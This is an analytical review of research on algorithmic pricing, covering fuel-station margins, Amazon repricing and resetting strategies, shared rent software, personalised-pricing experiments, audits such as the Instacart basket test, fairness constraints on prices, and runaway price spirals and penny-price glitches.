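Pricing software became widely available to German fuel stations in 2017, but there is no public list of the stations that bought it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from the stations' prices. They looked for structural breaks, which are dates when signs of automated pricing, such as the number of price changes a day and the speed of response to a rival, change abruptly and stay changed. A station that suddenly goes from four price changes a day to ten and responds to its rivals faster has probably installed new software. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

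A station might adopt software because local competition is changing, and a simple before-and-after comparison would then attribute the effects of that change to the software. To avoid this, the researchers used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station, because when a brand introduces software across the country, many stations get it for reasons unrelated to their own neighbourhood. The method still fails if the brand changed something else at the same time, such as its general pricing policy.

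Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with a local competitor. In their 2020 working paper, margins in two-station markets did not change when one station adopted pricing software, but rose by 28% when both did. The margin is only a small part of what drivers pay. If a station earns 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase adds about 2 cents to the price.

This pattern counts against two of the simpler explanations. If the software raised margins by reading demand better, margins should also have risen at stations with no local rival. If a speed advantage were enough, a single adopter should have raised margins in a two-station market, since *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* argues that one firm with a superior algorithm can start the harm to consumers.

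Collusion fits the pattern well, but so do other mechanisms that need software on both sides. The two programs could follow automatic rules that respond to each other, or run the matching experiments described by Douglas and colleagues. In the working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. That delay suggests learning, but it doesn't show whether the software learned or the managers adjusted its settings. Assad and colleagues couldn't force one station to cut its price and watch how the other responded, as researchers can in a simulation. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, later summed up the result by writing that adoption "may have softened competition".

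### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

Adoption dates are easier to get on Amazon. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses records from a company that sells repricing software, including the dates when sellers switched it on. Those sellers lowered their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%.

Prices fell because sellers of the same product compete for one "Buy Now" button, which usually goes to a cheap offer. In the online appendix, Musolff estimates that a seller can lose more than half its demand from that button when a rival cuts its price by 1%. Sellers therefore set the software to price slightly below the cheapest rival. On the first day with the software, the seller's price fell by 7% while the market price hardly moved. After 60 days, the market price was 9% lower, and the seller's offer held the button about 35% of the time, up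 from 26%.

If both sellers use this rule, their prices fall until one reaches its floor. Repricing companies offer a second strategy, called resetting. When competition pushes the price down to the seller's floor, the software raises it to the seller's ceiling and starts undercutting again. A rival whose software always charges one cent less will then raise its price too. Some tools reset on a schedule instead. In one configuration, SellerSnap's "Yo-Yo" rule raises the price to its maximum for 20 minutes every three hours. Informed advertises resets in the hours with the fewest sales "in order to help drive prices up".

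With resetting, the seller's floor and ceiling also determine when the software raises its price and how far. Suppose a product costs nothing to supply and its monopoly price is $10. If two sellers undercut each other in $1 steps from $16 to $4 and then jump back, the average price is $10. Musolff's model predicts that the average price will equal the monopoly price whenever profit falls equally on either side of the monopoly price. Buyers would then pay the monopoly price on average, even though they would see prices falling most of the time.

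In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, resetting eventually raised both rivals' prices and market prices by 11.4%. If prices had first fallen by the average 10%, that increase would return them to roughly their original level. Resetting may therefore undo a price war without pushing prices above their level before the software arrived, though that level may not have been competitive.

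Musolff treats resetting as tacit collusion, but the seller that resets relies on a rival's software to follow its price increase automatically, not on punishment. In the model, two sellers who both reset, or who both only undercut, end up charging no more than their costs. Resetting is therefore closer to competition softened by automatic reactions than to prices sustained by threats of punishment.

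The timing of the increase makes its cause less certain. Rivals' highest daily prices had barely changed 30 days after a seller began resetting, and were about 8% higher after 90 days. Software that undercuts automatically should follow a reset within minutes, so some of the increase may have come from slower changes, such as rivals adjusting their settings or costs rising. Sellers also chose when to turn on resetting, and may have done so because they expected the market to change.

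Price cycles were rare, even though Musolff studied products where at least one seller used a repricing tool. However, the test for a cycle missed many real ones because it required at least seven downward steps per cycle and at least four cycles in a row. The software may not always help the seller. Among 4,035 offers with data on costs and sales, both sales and profits fell after sellers switched it on, although Musolff warns that these sellers aren't typical.

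A more recent study of Amazon, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025), found lower prices in some categories where pricing algorithms are common. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports that the study repeated nearly 2,400 product searches, and that the lower prices appeared where shoppers considered few options. The paper points out that sellers also bid for advertising in search results, and that this cost feeds into their prices. If algorithms learn to bid less against each other, each seller's costs fall and prices can fall too. Buyers could then gain from sellers coordinating, though Amazon would earn less from advertising. The study compares categories, which may differ in other ways, so its evidence is weaker than a before-and-after comparison of the same sellers.

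### Rents set with shared software

American landlords often use software from the same company, RealPage, which settled a US government antitrust case in November 2025. The software only recommends rents, so it isn't quite a pricing agent, but managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of its recommendations. The fuel study doesn't address what happens when competitors share a supplier, as these landlords do.

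Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, combined yearly data on rents and occupancy for large apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used pricing software and when they started. By 2019 their data covered about 37,000 buildings, a quarter of which used the software. Until RealPage bought its main competitor in December 2017, most users had either RealPage's YieldStar or the rival product LRO.

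During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used the software charged lower rents and filled more of their apartments than other landlords in the same city and price range. In the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Collusion can't explain the lower rents in the recession, so they are strong evidence that the software helped landlords respond to demand. The higher rents in the recovery are consistent with both collusion and a better response to demand.

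Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods. Landlords who used the software charged more and had more empty apartments where a larger share of nearby buildings used the same software. The share using the other software made no clear difference. If the software only helped landlords respond to demand, users' rents and occupancy should move in the same direction as more buildings adopt it. Higher costs in some neighbourhoods could also explain higher rents and more empty apartments, so Calder-Wang and Kim also tested two models of how users set rents.

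In the first model, each owner maximises its own profit. In the second, all users of the same software maximise their joint profit. The second model implies higher rents because tenants have fewer places to go when many buildings raise rents together. A building that alone raises its rent by 1% loses an estimated 3.3% or so of its tenants, but if all the buildings in the data did so, they would lose an estimated 1.3%.

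The test works backwards from actual rents:

1. Calculate the markup each model predicts for each building.
2. Subtract it from the actual rent to get an implied cost.
3. Check whether unexplained differences in that cost are related to things that should affect markups but not costs, such as how many similar buildings compete nearby.

The correct model should leave no such relationship. For 2009 to 2017 in ten cities, the joint-profit model did significantly better among users of each product, with test scores of 2.93 for RealPage and 2.67 for LRO, where 1.96 is the usual threshold. There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two products. After RealPage bought LRO, the test couldn't clearly separate full coordination from competition, and the purchase had no detectable effect on rents. Calder-Wang and Kim attribute this to RealPage keeping the two systems separate.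 That is plausible, but the most natural before-and-after test still gives no support for coordination.

In 2019, the two models differed by about $25 per apartment per month. Across the 4.2 million apartments priced with the software nationwide, this comes to about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. Calder-Wang and Kim give the annual total as $1.5 billion, which doesn't match their monthly figure. The true effect could be larger, because their calculation leaves out any price increases other landlords made in response.

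The test shows only which of two models fits better, not that landlords agreed to anything or even that the software aims at joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim list innocent mistakes that could lead to the same rents, such as the software underestimating how many tenants a rent increase will drive away. Pooling information is another possibility, because sharing data can change prices even if every landlord competes, as Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) note in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. They are developing a model to separate the effect of sharing data from that of collusion.

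Harrington (2024) proposes a test for whether firms coordinate their decisions to adopt a supplier's software. In the model, adopters' average price rises with the number of adopters if firms coordinate, but not if they decide independently. In the neighbourhood results, rents rise with the number of users, as the model predicts under coordination. But the test depends on that model, and the neighbourhoods could also differ in costs.

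Critics have proposed another reason for the vacancies. According to a PYMNTS article that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, a landlord may rationally leave an apartment empty for a while in case demand picks up. The article also argues that landlords gain little from coordinating when buildings are nearly full, because a rival has few apartments to offer tenants who leave. This could explain why the estimated effect is only $25. It is harder to see why landlords would wait more often as neighbours adopt the same software.

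### The US government's estimate

The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a larger estimate in December 2024. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* estimated the cost of coordination at $3.8 billion for 2023, without counting any benefit from rents that respond better to demand. UC Berkeley School of Information's *How Algorithmic Collusion in Rent Pricing Works* puts the rent increase at roughly 4%, or over $800 a year for an affected apartment.

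That is about $67 a month, nearly three times Calder-Wang and Kim's $25. Much of the gap probably comes from treating users of YieldStar and LRO as one group. When Calder-Wang and Kim assumed that all of RealPage's customers coordinated, their figure rose to $53.

The Council of Economic Advisers also took a shortcut, described in its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024). It used two figures from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, in which a building loses 4.79% of its tenants if it alone raises rent by 1%, and buildings together lose 1.93% if they all do. The council then assumed that landlords who share software would lose a percentage between the two, depending on their share of the market. If they held a quarter of the market, they would lose about 4.1%, and the textbook markup formula implies rents about 5% higher than without coordination.

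The 2026 version of the study has lower figures, 3.26% and 1.30%, which give an increase of about 8.5% under the same formula. The result changes too much with its inputs to support a precise national total. Calder-Wang and Kim's building-by-building model is a better guide, though it relies on many more assumptions about renters.

### AI pricing jobs and company profits

*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study, covering many industries, but it measures software use only indirectly, through US job advertisements that mention pricing and require AI skills such as machine learning. These made up 0.12% of pricing jobs in 2010, 1.61% at their peak in 2021 and 1.34% in early 2024. It also matches the advertisements to the accounts of public companies.

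Between 2010 and 2023, a one-percentage-point rise in a company's AI share of pricing jobs was associated with 0.26% more growth in its markup (sales divided by the cost of goods sold) and 1.1% more growth in its sales. The markup result is statistically significant only after adjusting for companies' characteristics in 2010. It comes from medium-sized companies, as the smallest and largest thirds showed no clear effect. The markup result is also small, since the rise in the average AI share over the period would correspond to markup growth of about 0.3%.

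Companies that were already becoming more profitable may have hired more AI specialists as a result. The study also doesn't cover companies that buy pricing software from a supplier, as most of the Amazon sellers and landlords in the other studies do. A job advertisement that mentions pricing doesn't always concern the company's own prices. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026) report that the biggest advertiser was Deloitte, a consulting firm that may well have been hiring for its clients' projects. However, the main study's results still held without professional services firms.

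Sales and employment grew along with markups. Colluding firms usually sell less, so collusion isn't the most natural explanation. Adams, Liu and Miller interpret the results as price discrimination, where a company learns what different customers will pay. The main study explains the results with a model of a single firm that learns about its demand. Because that firm has no competitors, the model can't be used to test whether competition also weakened.

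### Why none of this isolates language models

No published field study isolates the effect of LLM agents. Most of the evidence is too old to cover them. The German study covers software that spread in 2017, the rent data end in 2019, and the adoption dates in the Amazon study end in 2020. The job data continue into 2024, but the list of AI skills has no entry for large language models, though it includes terms such as "AI chatbot" and "natural language processing".

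Newer data alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a price set by a language model looks like any other price. The German method could detect adoption because stations' pricing behaviour changed abruptly. A seller who replaces an ordinary repricing tool with an LLM agent might keep changing prices just as often, leaving no abrupt change to detect. A researcher would probably need records from the seller or the software supplier. Those records would have to include the model and the prompt, since both made a large difference in the experiments.

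A supplier could run a cleaner test by giving LLM agents to randomly chosen customers. To detect collusion, it would have to pick markets at random and give agents to every competitor in each. Otherwise the test could miss an effect like the one at German fuel stations, where margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations had adopted pricing software.

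## Studies of personalised and discriminatory prices

Studies of fuel stations, online sellers and landlords mostly measured average prices, which can hide differences between buyers. To find these differences, researchers have quoted customers random prices, had volunteers fill identical shopping baskets, and read documents from firms that sell pricing tools. There is good evidence that personalised prices can raise profits and that shoppers sometimes see different prices for the same item at the same time. There is much less evidence on whether software charges particular groups more, partly because outsiders can't see why a price differs.

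### Prices that vary by time, group or person

A price can vary by time, group or person. When it varies by time, everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price, as when a hotel room costs more on Saturday than on Tuesday or a taxi fare surges in an emergency. Prices vary by group when students get discounts or a chain charges more in one neighbourhood than in another. They vary by person when software uses data about each buyer to choose that buyer's price. In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), the retail analyst Neil Saunders says that personalised prices aren't widespread among mainstream retailers but are appearing more often.

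There is no sharp line between group pricing and personalised pricing. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) describes personalised pricing as an extreme form of group pricing, in which each combination of recorded features gets its own price. Perfect price discrimination, where every buyer pays the most they are willing to pay, exists only in theory. A firm can also price discriminate without personal data by offering everyone the same menu and letting buyers choose, for example with cheaper rides for people who don't mind waiting.

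### Who gains and who loses

Suppose a seller has a product that costs 1 to supply. Ten buyers would pay up to 10 for it, and ten others up to 6. At a price of 10, the seller earns 9 from each of ten buyers, or 90. At 6, it earns 5 from each of twenty buyers, or 100, so 6 is the best single price. The first ten buyers then each pay 4 less than they would have paid, so their total consumer surplus is 40. If software can tell the two groups apart, the seller charges the first group 10 and takes all 40.

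Suppose twelve buyers would pay 10 and eight would pay 6. The seller's best single price is 10, so the eight don't buy. Personalised prices let them buy at 6.

| Buyers | Best single price | Profit at that price | Consumer surplus at that price | Profit with personalised prices | Consumer surplus with personalised prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 10, ten at 6 | 6 | 100 | 40 | 140 | 0 |
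| Twelve at 10, eight at 6 | 10 | 108 | 0 | 148 | 0 |

The eight get the product, but they pay its full value to them, so their surplus is still zero. Buyers gain only if the software leaves them some surplus or makes mistakes. Suppose it misclassifies a quarter of each group in the second market. Three people who would have paid 10 are charged 6 and save 4 each, while two who would have paid 6 are quoted 10 and don't buy. The seller earns 126, still more than 108, and consumer surplus rises from 0 to 12.

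Whether personalised prices hurt buyers depends on what single price the seller would otherwise have charged everyone, and on who would not have bought at that price.

### How software can charge a group more without seeing race or age

Anti-discrimination laws protect traits such as race, sex and age. A firm's software can use a protected trait directly, for example by receiving each buyer's age, or through a proxy, which is data correlated with the trait, such as a postcode.

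In the first market above, the ten buyers who would pay 10 live in a district with one shop, and the ten who would pay 6 live in a district with several. Eight of the ten buyers in the first district are over 65, compared with two of the ten in the second. The software has data only on districts and sales, and learns to charge 10 in the first district and 6 in the second. Buyers over 65 then pay 9.20 on average, and the rest pay 6.80.

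The software never had buyers' ages, so deleting age from the data would change nothing here. Deleting the district might not help much either if buyers' devices or shopping hours also reveal roughly where they live.

The older buyers in this example pay more because they have few shops to choose from. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that personalised prices mostly work as discounts for price-sensitive buyers, who are often poorer. That is plausible where poorer people can shop around, but in a district with one shop they may be the ones with no alternative.

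### Personalised prices in a field experiment and a simulation

Dubé and Misra ran their experiments with ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service whose customers are businesses. In the first experiment, they quoted new customers random monthly prices and recorded who signed up. They then used machine learning to estimate how sensitivity to price varied with what ZipRecruiter knew about each business. In the second, they tested prices based on these estimates on a new set of customers. Few studies of personalised pricing have run such a test.

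ZipRecruiter had been charging $99 a month. The most profitable single price was $327, which would raise expected profit by 55%, and personalised prices would add another 19%. More than 60% of customers would be better off with personalised prices than with the $327 price, but total consumer surplus would fall because the customers willing to pay most would lose more than the others gained. The customers who gained tended to be smaller businesses, with about 10 employees compared with 20 for those who lost.

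The comparison with $327 matters a lot because customers had been paying $99. Shortly after the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its price to $249 for everyone. So the clearest effect on real customers was a uniform price two and a half times as high, which a ban on personalised pricing wouldn't have prevented.

Dubé and Misra also tested the effect of limiting the firm to some of its data. Every personalised scheme gave customers less total surplus than the $327 price, but in several cases limiting the data left them even worse off than letting the firm use all of it. This could happen if the firm could still identify customers who would pay more but could no longer identify those who needed a discount. A privacy rule that removes one kind of data could therefore harm the customers it is meant to protect.

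The profit gain may not carry over to other products. According to Dubé and Misra, an earlier study estimated that Netflix could raise its profit by only 0.8% if it personalised prices using demographic data alone.

A study of taxi rides in Prague, summarised in Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, found a similar split between winners and losers. Nicholas Buchholz and co-authors used 1.9 million ride requests from 2016 to 2018 on Liftago, a platform where drivers bid for each trip and riders choose among offers with different prices and waiting times. Because the same riders appear many times, the researchers could estimate how much each one cared about money and waiting. They then simulated other ways of setting prices.

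If the platform replaced the auction with its own price for each trip, the same for all riders, its profit would nearly triple and consumer surplus would fall by about a third. The share of requests that ended in a ride would drop from 62.6% to 47.1%. If it then personalised those prices, consumer surplus would fall by another 2% to 3%, but 62.5% of riders would gain. Surplus would almost triple for the riders most sensitive to both price and waiting, and fall by about half for the least sensitive. Drivers' profits would rise by more than 13%.

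A simulated menu that charged everyone more for a faster pickup raised the platform's profit by 0.7% to 0.9%, nearly as much as using each rider's past choices to judge how much they minded waiting. But personalising on price sensitivity as well raised profit by about 8%, so a platform would still have a strong motive to use riders' data.

These prices were simulated, and the figures assume that drivers would stay after their pay fell. Still, both studies suggest that a seller's power to set prices affects buyers more than its ability to personalise them.

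Both studies also concern a single seller's prices. With two sellers, a buyer whom one seller's program marks as willing to pay more may still get a low offer from the other. Suppose each program wrongly offers a low price to a quarter of the buyers who would pay more. Such a buyer has a 44% chance of at least one low offer if the programs err independently, but only a 25% chance if they are identical. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) proves more generally that, in a model of two rival firms, consumer welfare falls as their algorithms become more closely correlated. Shared pricing software can therefore hurt buyers even if it never coordinates prices.

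### The Instacart price test

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports five tests from September 2025 in which volunteers filled identical baskets at the same time on Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform. Groundwork, a progressive think tank, ran the tests with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. Each test covered one Safeway or Target store and up to 20 products. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent screenshots good enough to analyse.

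About 74% of the products had more than one price. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Total prices for whole baskets differed by about 7%.

Groundwork converts that 7% into about $1,200 a year for a household of four, but this overstates the likely cost. In its totals for each store, the most expensive basket cost 4% to 8% more than the cheapest. A household would pay $1,200 a year more than another only if it always got something like the most expensive basket and the other always got the cheapest. If Instacart assigned prices at random and reassigned them often, most of the difference would even out.

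The researchers found no meaningful link between the prices people saw and their age, race, gender, income or, where they had asked about it, past use of Instacart. Fourteen of the shoppers sat in the same conference room and got similar results to the rest, so location can't explain the price gaps. With a sample of 193, the researchers could probably detect an average gap of 1% or 2% between two large groups, but they might miss one that affected a small minority. The volunteers also weren't typical of American shoppers.

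Instacart replied that it had assigned shoppers to the tests at random, by product category and location, and had used no personal or demographic data. It said ten retailers took part and most customers saw a "standard price". The published figures for two products fit that description. At a Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw the top price for a box of crackers and 8% saw the lowest. At an Ohio Target, most shoppers saw pasta at $1.39, while 24% saw it at $1.19 and 13% at $1.43.

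Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge for its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

Some shoppers also saw different discounts on the same final price. Ketchup cost everyone $4.99 at one Safeway, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. Random assignment could explain this too, but Instacart said the tests were meant to help retailers keep groceries affordable, and showing people different original prices does not obviously do that.

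In December 2025 Instacart ended all tests of item prices on its platform. It said they had been neither dynamic nor surveillance pricing, according to Fortune (2025), which seems right on the available evidence. Random tests can still harm customers, because a seller can use them to learn how much it can charge. After its tests, ZipRecruiter charged everyone a higher price. Instacart advertised that its pricing software could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%.

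### What pricing firms sell

Companies' internal documents can show what data pricing tools use. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can compel firms to hand over such documents, obtained them from Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey and three pricing technology companies. According to the FTC's staff summary (2025), the six firms together had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops and online casinos.

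Some of the tools set prices for a whole store or group of stores. Others sort individual shoppers into segments and choose which promotions to show them. The inputs can include location, past purchases, mouse movements, products left in an online basket and how much of a video someone watched. Clients often supply their own customer records and can add information from data brokers, which collect and sell personal data. Several of the firms said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2% to 5% or margins by 1% to 4%, but the staff did not test these sales claims.

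The examples in the summary are all hypothetical, but they show how a firm could charge some people more without changing any listed price. A pharmacy could leave regular customers out of a promotion because they are likely to buy anyway. A shop could identify someone as a new parent and put expensive baby thermometers at the top of their search results. A bank's website could offer different credit cards to visitors whose browsers are set to Spanish, which correlates with ethnicity.

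In the FTC's press release, Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, went further than the summary, saying that retailers "frequently" used personal information to set targeted prices. The summary describes what the tools can do, says that work on their effects on prices is still under way, and notes that some of the firms denied offering individual prices. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the agency was publishing early impressions and hypothetical cases instead of robust findings. That criticism is fair on prices, but the summary is still useful evidence about what data the tools can collect.

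### Recommended prices at McDonald's

*Inside McDonald's push to have artificial intelligence price your Big Mac*, a September 2026 Reuters investigation carried by KSL, describes group pricing. McDonald's software analyses millions of daily transactions from nearly 14,000 restaurants and recommends a price for each item at each restaurant. Reuters saw screenshots showing that a restaurant's customers were rated as having "medium sensitivity" to price, based partly on "customer willingness to pay in your area".

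Business owners called franchisees run most of the restaurants, and three of them told Reuters that the software had widened price differences between restaurants. Reuters also found two company-run restaurants two miles apart in Fresno, California, that charged $5.69 and $6.89 for a Big Mac, but it couldn't confirm whether the software had caused the 21% gap. McDonald's says that costs vary between restaurants and that even nearby ones can belong to different markets.

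Another dispute is over who sets the price. Groundwork Collaborative's *Reinventing the McRipoff* (2026) quotes McDonald's reply that "AI does not set the price of a Big Mac". The company says that franchisees set their own prices, although it will assess the outcomes. Five franchisees told Reuters that McDonald's had pressured them to use the tools, and an internal document showed that it recorded how far they departed from the tools' price recommendations. In practice, the software may come close to being a pricing agent, even if a person has to approve each price.

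Prices could discriminate between neighbourhoods, as in the example of the two districts, even if everyone who buys a Big Mac at the same restaurant pays the same menu price. To test for this, a researcher would need to compare the recommended prices with the make-up of each neighbourhood and allow for rent, wages and nearby competitors. Reuters didn't report such a comparison.

### Language models that see a customer's name

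LLM agents could treat groups differently even without sales data, because their training text contains stereotypes. An auditor can test for this by sending a model the same request many times and changing only the name. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Amit Haim, Alejandro Salinas and Julian Nyarko used this method to ask GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, including in negotiations over a car. The advice was systematically worse for names associated with women and racial minorities. The gap shrank when the prompt included a relevant number to start from.

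These were older models giving advice, so the results don't show that a current LLM agent would quote customers different prices. A typical pricing prompt also contains a cost and recent prices, which may offer some protection. The risk is probably higher when an agent haggles. The office shops run by Claude gave discounts to customers who asked persuasively, so people paid different prices for the same stock. If the agent also knows customers' names, a firm would have to check who gets those discounts.

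Human sellers also discriminate when they haggle. Dubé and Misra cite a 2004 study by John List, which found that sports card dealers used minority status as a clue to how much a buyer would pay. An audit of an LLM agent should therefore compare its prices with those of the human sellers it would replace, as well as with a single price for everyone.

### What an outside audit can see

An outside audit can show that two people saw different prices for the same item, but it usually can't show why. The gap could come from a random test, a coupon, a difference in costs, a price change a minute earlier or a profile of the buyer. Shoppers are even less able to tell, because they don't see the prices other people are shown. The FTC's *The Rise of Surveillance Pricing* cites research finding that online grocers varied prices by delivery postcode and changed them several times a day, so even small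 differences in place or timing can spoil a comparison.

Auditors also have to choose between volunteers and invented accounts. Volunteers have real accounts with years of history, but they differ from each other in many ways at once. Invented accounts can differ in a single trait, but they may lack the history that the software uses. Repeating a test with the same people gives limited evidence of why prices differ. If the software draws a new random price each time, the people who pay most should keep changing. If the same people always pay most, the cause could be their data or a random group to which the software permanently assigned them.

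Identical listed prices don't rule out discrimination either. An audit that records only listed prices would miss the pharmacy's promotion and the new parent's search results.

Finding out why prices differ requires the seller's records of what data went into them and which test each shopper was in. In October 2026 the FTC ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to document the inputs, tools and procedures behind their prices. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that each company has 45 days to respond and that the orders are part of a study, not an accusation. *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (Durbin, 2026) reports that Delta, JetBlue, Instacart and Walmart deny using personal information to set individual prices. An audit of prices alone could hardly prove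 or disprove those denials.

### Fairness constraints and what they cost

A firm can set a fairness constraint, which limits how differently its software treats groups of customers. The constraint might require equal prices, equal access (the same share of each group buys) or equal surplus (the average person in each group gains the same amount). *Pricing with Fairness* (2019), by Maxime Cohen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei, compares rules of this kind, which conflict with one another.

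Suppose the product again costs 1 and there are two groups of 100 people. The most that people would pay is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in group A and from 0 to 6 in group B. At price p, the share who buy is (10 − p)/10 in group A and (6 − p)/6 in group B. The table shows the most profitable prices under each rule.

| Rule | Price for A | Price for B | Share of A who buy | Share of B who buy | Surplus of A | Surplus of B | Seller's profit |
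|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.50 | 3.50 | 45% | 42% | 101 | 52 | 307 |
| Prices at most 1.00 apart | 4.88 | 3.88 | 51% | 35% | 131 | 38 | 300 |
| Equal prices | 4.25 | 4.25 | 58% | 29% | 165 | 26 | 282 |
| Equal access | 5.63 | 3.38 | 44% | 44% | 96 | 57 | 306 |
| Equal surplus | 6.14 | 3.01 | 39% | 50% | 75 | 75 | 299 |

Equal prices reduce the seller's profit the most and give buyers the largest total surplus. But only group A gains, while group B loses half its surplus and three in ten of its buyers. If group B is poorer, an equal-price rule meant to protect it would make it worse off.

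Requiring equal access costs the seller almost nothing, but it forces a wider gap between the two prices than the seller would have chosen. Requiring equal surplus forces an even wider gap, with group A paying about twice as much as group B. The seller meets this requirement partly by raising group A's price, so group A loses more than group B gains.

No price can satisfy all three rules here. At any single price above zero, a larger share of group A buys. Even at a price of zero, the average person in group A would gain 5, compared with only 3 in group B. The rules are compatible only if both groups value the product in the same way, and then the seller has little reason to charge them differently.

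Limiting the gap between prices is a possible compromise. Halving the gap costs the seller only about a quarter as much as removing it, and group B loses about half as much. But a rule on prices can shut some people out completely. In the earlier market with twelve buyers at 10 and eight at 6, a seller required to set equal prices would charge everyone 10. Nobody would pay less, the eight would go without, and the seller would lose 40 in profit.

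Equal prices are by far the easiest rule to enforce. Software can check that two people get the same price for the same item at the same moment without knowing anything about them. To enforce equal access, the firm has to know which group each customer belongs to, and it may be unwilling or not allowed to collect that information. To enforce equal surplus, it also has to estimate what people would have been willing to pay, including those who didn't buy. Each rule would have to apply to the price after coupons and refunds, because an agent could list equal prices and still give discounts to only one group.

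## Recorded price errors, spirals and spikes

Price changes over time can harm people even if everyone pays the same price at any given moment, but most are useful. A grocer that marks down yoghurt on its last day sells food it would otherwise throw away, and when a hotel charges more on Saturday, some guests come on Tuesday instead.

Harmful volatility is price movement that costs buyers or sellers money and either doesn't reflect a real change in cost, stock or demand, or leaves the people affected no practical way to respond, such as waiting or buying elsewhere. A price change doesn't qualify just because it is large or frequent. A mattress priced at a penny because of a software fault meets the first condition, and a taxi fare that quadruples while people are trying to leave a dangerous area meets the second.

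### The $23 million book

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen, in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes watching the two prices climb and working out the rules behind them:

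1. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook.
2. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

Eisen guesses that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper, while bordeebook had none and would have had to buy one from another seller to fill an order. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they raise both prices by about 27% per cycle (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268).

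The recorded prices confirm both multipliers. According to Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011), bordeebook's first recorded price was $2,198,177.95, which is 1.270589 times profnath's price. Applying both multipliers to bordeebook's price twice gives $3,536,675, within a dollar of the price Eisen saw at the end of the next day. Ten such cycles give $23,698,697, which is $41 more than the peak on 18 April. According to a CNN report quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, which fits roughly one cycle a day.

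Nobody recorded when the spiral began. If it had always run at one cycle a day, bordeebook's price would have passed $100 around 25 February, 42 cycles before Eisen's first visit. A $100 ceiling on either seller's price would have stopped the spiral. If bordeebook had set the ceiling, its copy would have stayed at $100 and profnath's at $99.83. If profnath had set it, profnath's copy would have stayed at $100 and bordeebook's at $127.06.

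A ceiling of $1,000 would have worked almost as well, because prices were growing so fast that it would have stopped the spiral only ten days later than a $100 ceiling. It might also have suited the sellers better. On 19 April profnath cut its price to $106.23 and bordeebook followed with $134.97, and a $100 ceiling would have blocked both prices. Bordeebook's price was still 1.27 times profnath's, so bordeebook was evidently using the same rule as before.

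Two such rules send prices spiralling up if the product of their multipliers is above 1, and down if it is below 1. If each seller had charged 0.9983 times the other's price, the price would have halved in about 200 cycles, which would take nearly seven months at one cycle a day but about two days at one every 15 minutes.

Absurd prices can have causes other than two programs reacting to each other. Fortune (2020) quotes the pricing consultant Patrick Campbell as saying that low stock at a supplier can also make algorithmic prices "go a little nutty".

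### Goods sold for a penny

A price that is far too low attracts buyers within minutes, so it does more damage than a price of $23 million, which nobody pays. Between 7 and 8 pm on Friday 12 December 2014, a fault in RepricerExpress, a tool for Amazon sellers, cut the prices of thousands of items on Amazon's UK site to as little as 1p.

The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas* reports that one toy seller received 1,600 orders in that hour, and that Amazon had marked more than £30,000 worth of them as dispatched before anyone could cancel. One customer ordered 59 mobile phones at a penny each. A video games shop shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for £146.59, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of the orders.

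The cause is uncertain. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes a self-reinforcing loop like the book spiral, except that it drove prices down. But Channel 4 News reported the same day that the cause was still unclear. A fault inside the tool seems more likely than an ordinary price war, because the prices of unrelated products from many sellers collapsed within the same hour.

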